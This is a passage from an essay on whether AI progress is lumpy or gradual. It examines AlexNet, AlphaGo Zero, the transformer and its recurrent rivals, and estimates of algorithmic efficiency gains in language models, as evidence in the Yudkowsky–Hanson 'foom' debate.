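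The scale was new. The ImageNet dataset supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games, do many simple calculations at once, which made it practical to train a network with 60 million weights. Two GPUs trained it in less than a week. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had already used convolutional networks on GPUs to win a traffic-sign contest in 2011. AlexNet also included refinements, and the paper reports the separate effects of some of them. Normalising the signals between neighbouring units cut the error by 1.2 percentage points, and changing how the network summarised nearby signals cut it by 0.3.

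AlexNet's lead lasted about a year. Krizhevsky published his code, most of the leading entries in 2013 were convolutional networks, and that year's winner missed on fewer than 12% of the photographs. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated in 2020 that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. That gain came through a series of network designs from different groups.

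AlexNet fits Hanson's claim that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. But it also gives Yudkowsky some support, because three people with two consumer graphics cards beat the field by a wide margin, using an approach that most computer-vision researchers had neglected for years. Christiano's argument from investment doesn't rule this out, since few people were spending much on neural networks in 2012.

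### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind announced its Go program AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. It had first trained earlier versions of AlphaGo on human games, but it gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules, and the program started with random moves.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains how AlphaGo Zero learned. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its first choices are closer to the moves the search preferred and its estimates are closer to the actual result. A better network makes the search stronger, so the next games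 provide better training data.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's AI chips (TPUs) in that match, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger network then trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

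The table gives each version's rating on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning.

| Version | First known for | Elo rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beating top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 |
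| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Learning without human games, October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 |

AlphaGo Zero contributed only 16% of the total rise. Master already had the same learning algorithm and network design, but it started from human games and used some handcrafted features. Removing human knowledge therefore added at most 327 points. The switch to the new algorithm and network accounts for most of the earlier 1,119-point gain.

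It is less clear which part of that switch mattered most. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the change of algorithm. But when Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same set of games, residual connections, which let signals skip past layers, added over 600 Elo points. Using one network both to choose moves and to judge positions, where AlphaGo Lee had used two, added about 600 more. Residual networks came from image recognition, the line of work that AlexNet had revived. The games in this comparison came from AlphaGo Zero itself, so we can't tell from this test how well the same networks would have done without the new algorithm.

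AlphaGo Zero's algorithm also had precursors. Earlier programs had learned backgammon and checkers by playing against themselves, and the search method dated from 2006. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* describes AlphaGo Zero as a combination of residual networks, a shared network and Expert Iteration, a method of learning from search that another group also published in 2017.

### Yudkowsky's claim and Hanson's reply

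Two days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the result favoured his position over Hanson's. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program became stronger by discarding all of it. A single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design, whereas Hanson expected progress to need many components from many companies. Go programs had also gone from no match for professionals to far better than them in about two years, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against such rapid gains.

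Yudkowsky's strongest point is about human knowledge. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games, and the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. But Go is unusually favourable to this approach, because a computer can play unlimited practice games and always determine who won. The simplicity of the design is also misleading, because training took a lot of computation. The four TPUs at the start of Yudkowsky's post are what the program needed to play a game, and training took far more. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor program, used about 41 TPU-years for its main Go run.

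Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for simple tools that do very well at narrow tasks. He added on Overcoming Bias that one big advance in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how AI advances vary in size, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how earthquakes vary. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

A Bayesian calculation shows when this is right. Suppose a large advance arrives in 15% of years if AI progress is lumpy and in 5% if it is granular, and someone starts 20% confident that it is lumpy. Each year with a large advance triples the odds of lumpiness, and each year without one multiplies them by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89.

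| Large advances in ten years | Probability that progress is lumpy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 76% |

One large advance in a decade barely moves the probability of lumpiness from 20%, because the nine years without one are nearly as strong evidence against it. Two in a decade raise it to 48%, and two in consecutive years, with no quiet years counted, would raise it to 69%. Hanson's reply therefore holds on these numbers, but it depends on the assumption that large advances come about every 20 years under the granular view. If they came only once a century under that view, a single large advance in ten years would raise the probability of lumpiness from 20% to 49%.

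We can't fairly count AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which were only five years apart, as Hanson's two without a definition of "large" chosen in advance, because people remember them for being so successful. The dispute is also about advances that improve a very wide range of abilities. AlphaGo Zero's result was in one game, while AlexNet's approach spread through much of computer vision. The transformer, published in 2017 like AlphaGo Zero, is a better candidate for a broad advance.

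### How soon others matched AlphaGo Zero

Programmers copied the design almost at once. The code repository for Leela Zero, an open version of AlphaGo Zero, dates to 24 October 2017, six days after DeepMind's announcement, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The trained weights were much harder to reproduce. Leela Zero's developers estimated that recomputing them would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so they asked volunteers to donate computing time.

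A large company could go faster. Facebook began its own version, ELF OpenGo, in early 2018 and released the code and trained model on 2 May, six and a half months after AlphaGo Zero was announced. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reports that it won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players and beat Leela Zero by 198 games to 2. Tian, Ma and colleagues trained a later version on 2,000 GPUs, and it reached superhuman strength in nine days (*ELF OpenGo*, 2019). They considered it roughly comparable to DeepMind's smaller network, which had trained for three days. The Chinese company Tencent also built a strong version, PhoenixGo, and made its trained network publicly available (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

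By December 2017 DeepMind had AlphaZero, which took eight hours to reach the strength of AlphaGo Zero after three days of training, though the hardware used for the two is hard to compare. DeepMind's lead at any given level of play was still well under a year, and compute was a bigger obstacle for rivals than understanding the idea.

AlphaGo Zero's celebrated advance made this result possible, and many small improvements then reduced the computation it required. Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, built a program called KataGo that overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about one-fiftieth of the computation. He removed six groups of techniques one at a time and found that each had sped up training by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65, for a combined factor of about 9.1. Wu thinks this is an underestimate, because some techniques became more useful in longer runs, and he attributes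 some of the remaining gap between 9.1 and 50 to engineering. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) also describes KataGo as reaching superhuman level much faster than the other open versions.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

A 2023 forum post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, checked the two men's wider record of predictions. To avoid cherry-picking, it took the predictions from the book of their debate and kept only those on which strong evidence had since appeared. It gave each point to the man whose followers would have been less surprised by events.

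| Yudkowsky's position | Whose view did better |
|---|---|
| CYC, the hand-built store of facts, is unpromising | Yudkowsky |
| AI will arrive before computer emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AI systems can't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project rarely help another | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson |
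| AI can do without most human knowledge | Unclear |
| A few insights separate AI from human level | Leaning towards Hanson, but disputed |

The author concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. The last row is the most relevant to lumpiness. Yudkowsky had estimated that about ten insights were missing, perhaps only one or two of them important. He later said he had also predicted that simple designs would work across many subjects, but the author searched the book and found no clear statement of this.

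Several commenters objected to the third row, saying that developers mostly train new language models from scratch and can't simply merge the knowledge of two finished models. Others replied that averaging two models' weights can work if the models share their early training, and that distillation works in more cases. Hanson's point seems more likely to hold for methods than for learned content, since a better network design can help almost anyone who uses neural networks.

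Another commenter thought the scoring favored Hanson too much because it took his predictions out of context. In 2008 he had praised CYC and expected AI to need much custom engineering, so he would hardly have predicted that one simple network could learn so many skills from text. This is a serious objection, although Hanson was right that AI would need vast amounts of content and computing.

The score on compute held up better. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability. One commenter pointed out that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while efficiency at AlexNet's task improved 44-fold. Measured in doublings, better algorithms therefore supplied less than 30% of the combined gain. Another commenter doubted that the 44-fold figure was a good measure of algorithmic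 progress in general, since it comes from one task. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that researchers with today's papers could have achieved a lot on 2008 hardware. They may be right about what was possible in principle, but to defend his forecast they also need to explain why nobody did it.

The sharpest disagreement was over GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. The author leaned towards Hanson partly because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter replied that the transformer was a very simple idea, and that GPT-4 mainly applied far more compute to it, which took a lot of engineering. The first system to reach a new level often contains many clumsy fixes that later developers remove. The commenter expected that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with very simple code,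 and that at most two concrete insights would explain the difference from GPT-3.

The author answered that the dispute mixes several questions, including whether improvements arrive gradually, whether many people make them (where Hanson does well), and whether the finished AI is simple (where Yudkowsky does well). A short program can come from years of trial and error by thousands of people, so simple code wouldn't show that it came from a few insights. If most of GPT-4's advantage came from compute, GPT-4 is weak evidence for either large or small insights.

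## The transformer as a test case

The transformer improved far more abilities than AlphaGo Zero did, so it is a better test of whether AI advances through a few large insights. In June 2017, eight researchers at Google introduced it as a design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

### How self-attention works

The LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, reads a text one token at a time. It updates its memory, a fixed-length list of numbers, after every token. It can't start on the thousandth token until it has finished the first 999, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is mostly idle. Anything it needs from the first token must also survive 999 updates.

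Self-attention connects every token directly to every other one. The network represents each token as a list of numbers (512 of them in the smaller 2017 model) and updates all the lists in four steps:

1. It multiplies each token's list by three grids of learned weights. This produces three new lists, called the token's query, key and value.
2. To update a token, it compares that token's query with every token's key. It multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, which gives a relevance score for each token.
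3. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, because very large scores would slow down learning. A function called softmax then turns them into positive weights that add up to one.
4. It averages all the values using these weights, and uses the average to update the token's list.

As a formula, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and d as the length of a key:

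Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose a network is processing "The cat slept because it" and updating the list for "it". If "cat" has a score of 3 after the division in step three and the other four words have 0, "cat" gets e³/(e³ + 4), or 83% of the weight, and the others get about 4% each. The new list for "it" then consists mostly of information about the cat.

The smaller 2017 model did this eight times in parallel in each layer, with different weights each time, so it could track several relationships at once. Vaswani and colleagues found that some of these parallel calculations, called "heads", connected the word "making" to "more difficult" later in the sentence. The calculation ignores word order, so the network starts by adding a numerical code for each token's position.

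During training, the developer already has the whole passage, so the network can predict the next token at every position at once. A mask hides the later tokens from each position so the network can't copy the answer. A transformer still has to write new text one token at a time.

Self-attention takes a lot of computation when texts are long. For n tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, the arithmetic in a self-attention layer grows as n² × d, compared with n × d² for a recurrent layer like the LSTM's. If d is 512 and we ignore constant factors, self-attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence but about 100 times as much for a 50,000-token document.

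### What the 2017 paper added

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for translation in 2014. Their recurrent network could draw on relevant words of the original sentence as it produced the translation. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports that attention added 2.8 points to an English–German translator's BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Feeding in the original sentence backwards added 1.3 points, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, added 1.4. By 2016 other researchers were using self-attention, which applies attention within a single text, for tasks such as reading comprehension.

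Most of the transformer's other parts were also recent inventions from elsewhere, such as the residual connections that helped AlphaGo Zero. Layer normalisation (2016) keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and the Adam optimiser (2014) adjusts the step size for each weight separately during training.

Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and relied on attention alone to carry information between words. They also added the scaling in step three and multiple heads. According to a note in the paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling and the multiple heads, and Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants". So even this famous insight took a lot of trial and error before publication.

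The table compares the results with those of earlier systems. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. GNMT was Google's recurrent translator, and ConvS2S was a Facebook design that used convolutions.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute in FLOPs (German / French) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10^19 / 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10^18 / 1.5 × 10^20 |
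| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10^19 / 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The larger transformer trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs. It beat the best earlier ensemble by two BLEU points on English-to-German translation, with less than a third of the training compute. The English-to-French result is less clear, because the paper gives a score of 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. The lower score would still beat every earlier single model, but not the best ensemble.

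The transformer's translation scores alone did not suggest a revolution. Its two-point gain was about what attention had brought to recurrent translators two years earlier. Its saving in compute was more unusual. Parts borrowed from earlier work, such as dropout, also mattered a great deal. In tests on the smaller model, reducing the number of attention heads from eight to one lowered the score by 0.9 points, while removing dropout lowered it by 1.2.

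### Publication and spread

Google's researchers published the method and released their code. About a year later, in 2018, OpenAI, an important rival, used the transformer for its first GPT model. Google used it the same year for BERT, a model for analysing text.

The largest gains in ability came years after the original 2017 paper. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as the larger 2017 transformer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after the paper, and GPT-4 followed in 2023, trained with nearly a million times the compute of that 2017 model. In the meantime, researchers had to learn how to train large networks, what data to use and how to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

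Google invented the transformer but did not have the first big commercial success with it. *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that in 2020 Google had a chatbot called Meena that scored better than similar systems, but held it back because of worries about risk. Shazeer, who had worked on Meena, was unhappy with the decision and left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal worth about $2.7 billion. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that he left again in June 2026 for OpenAI, the same week that John Jumper, known for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

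This history shows that a major insight can fail to give its inventors a lasting lead, but not what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer secret. Rivals were already close, since Facebook had published ConvS2S, which also trained in parallel, a month before Google published the transformer. Google also had little reason for secrecy in 2017, when the transformer looked like a better and cheaper way to translate. An insight that needs years of scaling before anyone sees its full value is hard to monopolise, because its discoverers will probably publish it before then. Today's developers are more secretive and can test ideas at much larger scale, so they might recognise the next such insight sooner.

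### One large idea or many small ones

The best argument for calling the transformer a single large insight is that its core fits on a page and the field still relies on it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it could account for between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. It describes progress as long periods of refinement with occasional changes of architecture. It also warns that researchers have hardly studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

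Hanson's view explains other parts of the transformer's history better. The transformer combined existing components and needed years of further work by many groups before it had much effect on the world, as he expects of fundamental insights.

The transformer was still a large advance, even though its benefits came slowly. GNMT already had attention and residual connections in 2016, but its recurrence meant it had to process text word by word. Removing the recurrence was a single decision that made much larger training runs practical. If we judge lumpiness by each advance's share of the total gain, the transformer is the strongest example in language AI.

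The transformer is much weaker evidence for a foom. Transformers eventually sped up AI research, once language models could write good code, but by then every leading developer was using them.

### Whether another design would have served

If the transformer had never existed, researchers might have found another way to train on long texts in parallel. Several newer designs do this with a different kind of recurrence. In a simplified version, the network multiplies its memory by a number at each step and adds the new input. With a multiplier of 0.5, a starting memory of zero and inputs of 8, 4 and 2, the final memory is 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 + 2, or 6. A computer can calculate the three terms at the same time. An LSTM also passes its memory through a curved function at each step, so a computer can't split its calculation into separate terms like these.

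*Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes the main variants. Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of recurrence from the mathematics of systems that change over time, and it adjusts its update rule to each token. RWKV reworks attention into a recurrence. Peng, Zhang and colleagues' *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) presents its seventh version. Mamba and RWKV both need a constant amount of memory while generating text, however long the text is.

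These designs do well in tests at moderate scale. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs of models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. At equal training compute, xLSTM had the lower loss throughout. The comparison may favour xLSTM somewhat, because both designs used a training recipe from the xLSTM project and the transformers followed the older Llama 2 design. One of the team, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM.

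*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) reports a similar advantage. With 1.5 billion parameters, the best Mamba-3 model averaged 57.6% on a set of language tests, against 55.4% for a transformer trained on the same data. But the transformer was substantially better at retrieving information from earlier in a text. A recurrent model must compress all earlier text into a fixed amount of memory, so Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use recurrent layers mainly in hybrids that keep some attention.

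The clearest comparison of a hybrid with a transformer is in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). Merrill, Li and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an existing 7-billion-parameter transformer, with recurrent layers. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer.

Smaller experiments by the same team suggest why a mixture helps. Transformers were nearly perfect at looking up one entry in a long list, but failed when they had to follow a variable through many changes. Recurrent models had the opposite weakness, and hybrids did both well. The team fitted scaling laws to all three designs and found no statistically significant difference between their exponents. The hybrid's advantage was closer to a fixed reduction in the data needed, which the team projected at 1.3 to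 1.9 times fewer tokens for models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

At the largest scales, developers have adopted hybrids but not purely recurrent models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that mixes Mamba and attention layers. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that purely recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and that recent hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 all keep a minority of full-attention layers. *M²RNN* (2026) describes one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones as common practice. A few attention layers seem to provide much of the benefit, but nobody has yet shown that a frontier model can do without them.

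The rough parity between designs could mean that any reasonable network would have reached similar abilities with enough data and compute, which would support Hanson. But LSTMs were reasonable networks too, and they appear to have scaled much worse. The successful designs all train in parallel and still carry information over long distances. If that combination was the real insight, it was a large advance even though several designs can achieve it. Byrnes could argue instead that these designs reach the same limit because they all learn by predicting text.

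The newer designs also drew on the transformer. Mamba-3 copies the transformer's overall layout, and xLSTM alternates its memory layers with the kind of processing layers that transformers use. Their success shows that substitutes exist, but not that anyone would have found them by 2018. ConvS2S suggests that researchers would not have waited long for a usable parallel design, though ConvS2S connected distant words less directly than the transformer and might not have scaled as well.

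Even if Google had kept the transformer secret, a rival laboratory could have competed using a somewhat less efficient design, if it had the compute to train that design at scale.

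## How large one algorithmic advance is

The size of a training run affects how much a less efficient design would hold a rival back. If an old method needs 6 × 10^18 FLOPs to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10^18, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is three. The transformer's gain appears to grow with compute, which makes it hard to say how big an insight the transformer was. Most estimates have treated the gain from an advance as fixed.

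### How the gain depends on scale

Suppose an old method, the LSTM, and a new one, the transformer, both follow scaling laws. At compute C, the LSTM's loss above its floor is a_L · C^(−α_L) and the transformer's is a_T · C^(−α_T). The constant a sets each curve's height, and the exponent α sets its steepness.

Let G be the gain when the old method uses compute C. The new method then reaches the same loss with C/G:

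a_L · C^(−α_L) = a_T · (C/G)^(−α_T)

Solving for G gives

G = (a_L / a_T)^(1/α_T) · C^(1 − α_L/α_T)

If the exponents are equal, C is raised to the power zero, so the gain is the same for training runs of every size. The advance is scale-invariant, and the two curves are parallel lines on a chart with logarithmic axes. If the new method has the larger exponent, its line is steeper and the gain grows as training runs get bigger.

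With α_L/α_T = 0.75, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, C, so 10,000 times more compute makes the gain ten times larger. The table starts from an assumed fivefold gain.

| Old method's compute (FLOPs) | Gain | New method's compute for the same loss (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5× | 2 × 10^14 |
| 10^19 | 50× | 2 × 10^17 |
| 10^23 | 500× | 2 × 10^20 |

By the same formula, the gain shrinks as compute falls. In this example it reaches one, meaning no improvement, at about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOPs, and below that the new method is worse than the old one. A researcher who tested it only on very small models would have good reason to drop it.

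The gain also depends on the target level of performance. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, near the best that models could then reach without extra training data, the estimated halving time was 0.67 months.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each passing year multiplies a model's effective parameters and effective data by fixed factors. These factors capture the improvement that the actual parameters and data don't explain, which the team counts as algorithmic progress.

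On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more than algorithms did.

Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. The halving time is also very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months in the published conference version. At 22 months, nine years of progress would yield only about a 30-fold gain.

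In the conference version, they also estimate that the transformer lowers the loss by 5.4%, which is equivalent to using 9.6 times the compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That is about 23% of all algorithmic progress, measured in doublings. The fitted curves are very flat, so a small cut in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.05, a 5.4% cut would be equivalent to only about three times the compute.

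The estimated gain from the transformer can barely grow with scale, because the model only allows it to cut the loss by the same percentage at every size. The gain is 8.4 for a run of 10^22 FLOPs and 9.6 for a run a thousand times larger. Ho and colleagues warned that some innovations might matter only at large scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later estimate based on benchmark scores, also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, because its data can't test the alternative.

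### Testing the parts separately

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by experiment. They trained a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that target because every version could reach it.

The largest gain, equivalent to using 1.87 times the compute, came from normalising the signals before each layer's main calculation rather than after it, as in the original transformer. Replacing plain gradient descent, an older way of adjusting the weights, with the AdamW optimiser gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer method of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function (the curve that each unit applies to its input) gave a 1.17-fold gain. Changing the schedule for shrinking the training steps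 over time made less than a 5% difference. The team also noticed that papers introducing a technique tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others.

The gains measured for separate improvements don't multiply when the improvements are combined. Multiplying the gains from four refinements made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold increase in compute efficiency, but a transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, and a tester would then give the modern engine too much credit.

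These totals depend somewhat on the method. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted scaling laws gives a total of 2.7 rather than 1.33 for the four refinements. Either way, multiplying the published gains of many small improvements overestimates their combined effect, which weakens one kind of evidence for granular progress.

Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other papers: a factor of two for mixture-of-experts designs, three for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor came to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

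### The steeper curve

The transformer's advantage grows with compute, and this is the largest part of their answer. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each design. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a transformer built in the 2017 style, a ratio of 0.75, as in the example above. The gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at the smallest scale they report, 29 at a larger one, and about 77 when they extended the curves further.

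A modern transformer had an exponent of 0.093, close to that of the 2017 design, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the refinements since 2017 as scale-invariant. This is a reasonable approximation, but the slight difference in exponent would roughly double the gain over the seven orders of magnitude between their small models and the large ones of 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other advance that strongly depends on scale, a change in how developers divide compute between network size and training text, which required no new design. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. The 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues implied that most extra compute should go into larger networks. DeepMind's Chinchilla study concluded in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. For 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the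 formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper give about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under the Kaplan rule, but about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule.

At 10^19 FLOPs, the two rules do about equally well. At 1.3 × 10^22, a developer following the Kaplan rule needs 3.7 times as much compute as one following the other rule. The same formula gives a factor of about 46 at 10^25, while Ho and colleagues calculated a factor of only two to four for the largest models of their time. The factor of 46 assumes that developers would have kept following the Kaplan rule far beyond the sizes it was based on, without noticing the problem.

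The three contributions at the compute of a leading 2023 model, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, multiply to about 3,360:

| Advance | Gain | Share of progress, counted in doublings | Total gain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% | about 10× |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 16% | about 900× |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6× | 12% | about 1,300× |

These shares have to be logarithmic, counted in doublings, to add up to 100%. The last column shows how much of the total gain would be lost without each advance: 73% without the Chinchilla rule, 62% without the scale-invariant improvements, and 99.7% without the transformer. Those percentages add up to far more than 100.

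These figures come from a revised version of the paper. Many commentaries quote the first version, which put the total at 6,930 for 2023 and above 20,000 for 2025. The 2026 conference abstract still gives 6,930. The revision halved the total, but the two scale-dependent advances account for nearly 90% of it in both versions.

By this count, the efficiency of language-model training has improved unevenly, with some advances contributing much more than others. But the largest advance took years to have its full effect. A developer who kept using only 10^16 FLOPs would have gained perhaps 20-fold in efficiency from all the new algorithms together, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring from better hardware in ten years.

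### Why the reference method matters

Suppose a company trains the same transformer design every year with four times as much compute as the year before. If the LSTM's scaling exponent is 0.75 times the transformer's, an LSTM needs 4^(1/0.75), or about 6.35, times as much compute each year to match it. The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM therefore grows by a factor of 6.35/4, or about 59% a year. An analyst who used the LSTM as the reference would report this as rapid algorithmic progress, even though the company never changed its algorithm.

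Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with their own fitted curves. They take a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design. The efficiency of the series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it does not improve when measured against ordinary transformers, because it is always twice theirs.

This makes estimates like Ho and colleagues' harder to interpret, because they are based on a long series of models that were also growing. Part of the progress that seems to come from a steady series of new ideas may come from one old idea that helps more as companies spend more.

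It also affects forecasts of what would happen if compute stopped growing. The usual model treats capability as algorithm quality, A, multiplied by training compute, T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that this is wrong for past progress and offers an extreme alternative where capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Real algorithms probably fall between the two models.

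### How reliable the figures are

The 3,360 figure depends on a very long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOPs, and the first version of the paper extended their results to 10^23. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need roughly 10^25 FLOPs to match a 2023-scale transformer, which is about as much as GPT-4's training used. Nobody has trained an LSTM at close to that scale, and the trend might change well before reaching it.

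A small error in the exponents would also change the total a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent advances accounted for most of it in every case, so the claim that progress was lumpy is much more secure than the estimate of the total.

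The LSTM may also have suffered from poor tuning, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. In their checks, two layers did worse than one at every size, and dropout, which earlier LSTM researchers recommended, raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But they also note that researchers long thought plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Better settings could do the same for the LSTM.

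Another feature of the experiments, their short training passages, probably favours the LSTM. Each passage was only 128 tokens long, and transformers have their greatest advantage on long texts. Ho and colleagues thought tests on passages of more than 1,000 tokens might show a larger gain from the transformer. It isn't clear which of these two effects is stronger.

The experiments also leave out better data, for which Gundlach and colleagues rely on other papers, and everything that happens after pretraining. Their figure of 3,360 therefore measures only the efficiency of pretraining methods. The transformer's 72% is a share of that gain, so its share of all progress in AI must be smaller.

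Another objection is that estimates based on published models, including Ho and colleagues', assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, some of the algorithms' effect is attributed to the data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If better algorithms lead laboratories to use less data, the estimate is too high.

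Whitfill ran simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He suspects that in practice the bias is upwards. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit, so as a first guess their estimate of the rate of progress is nine times too high.

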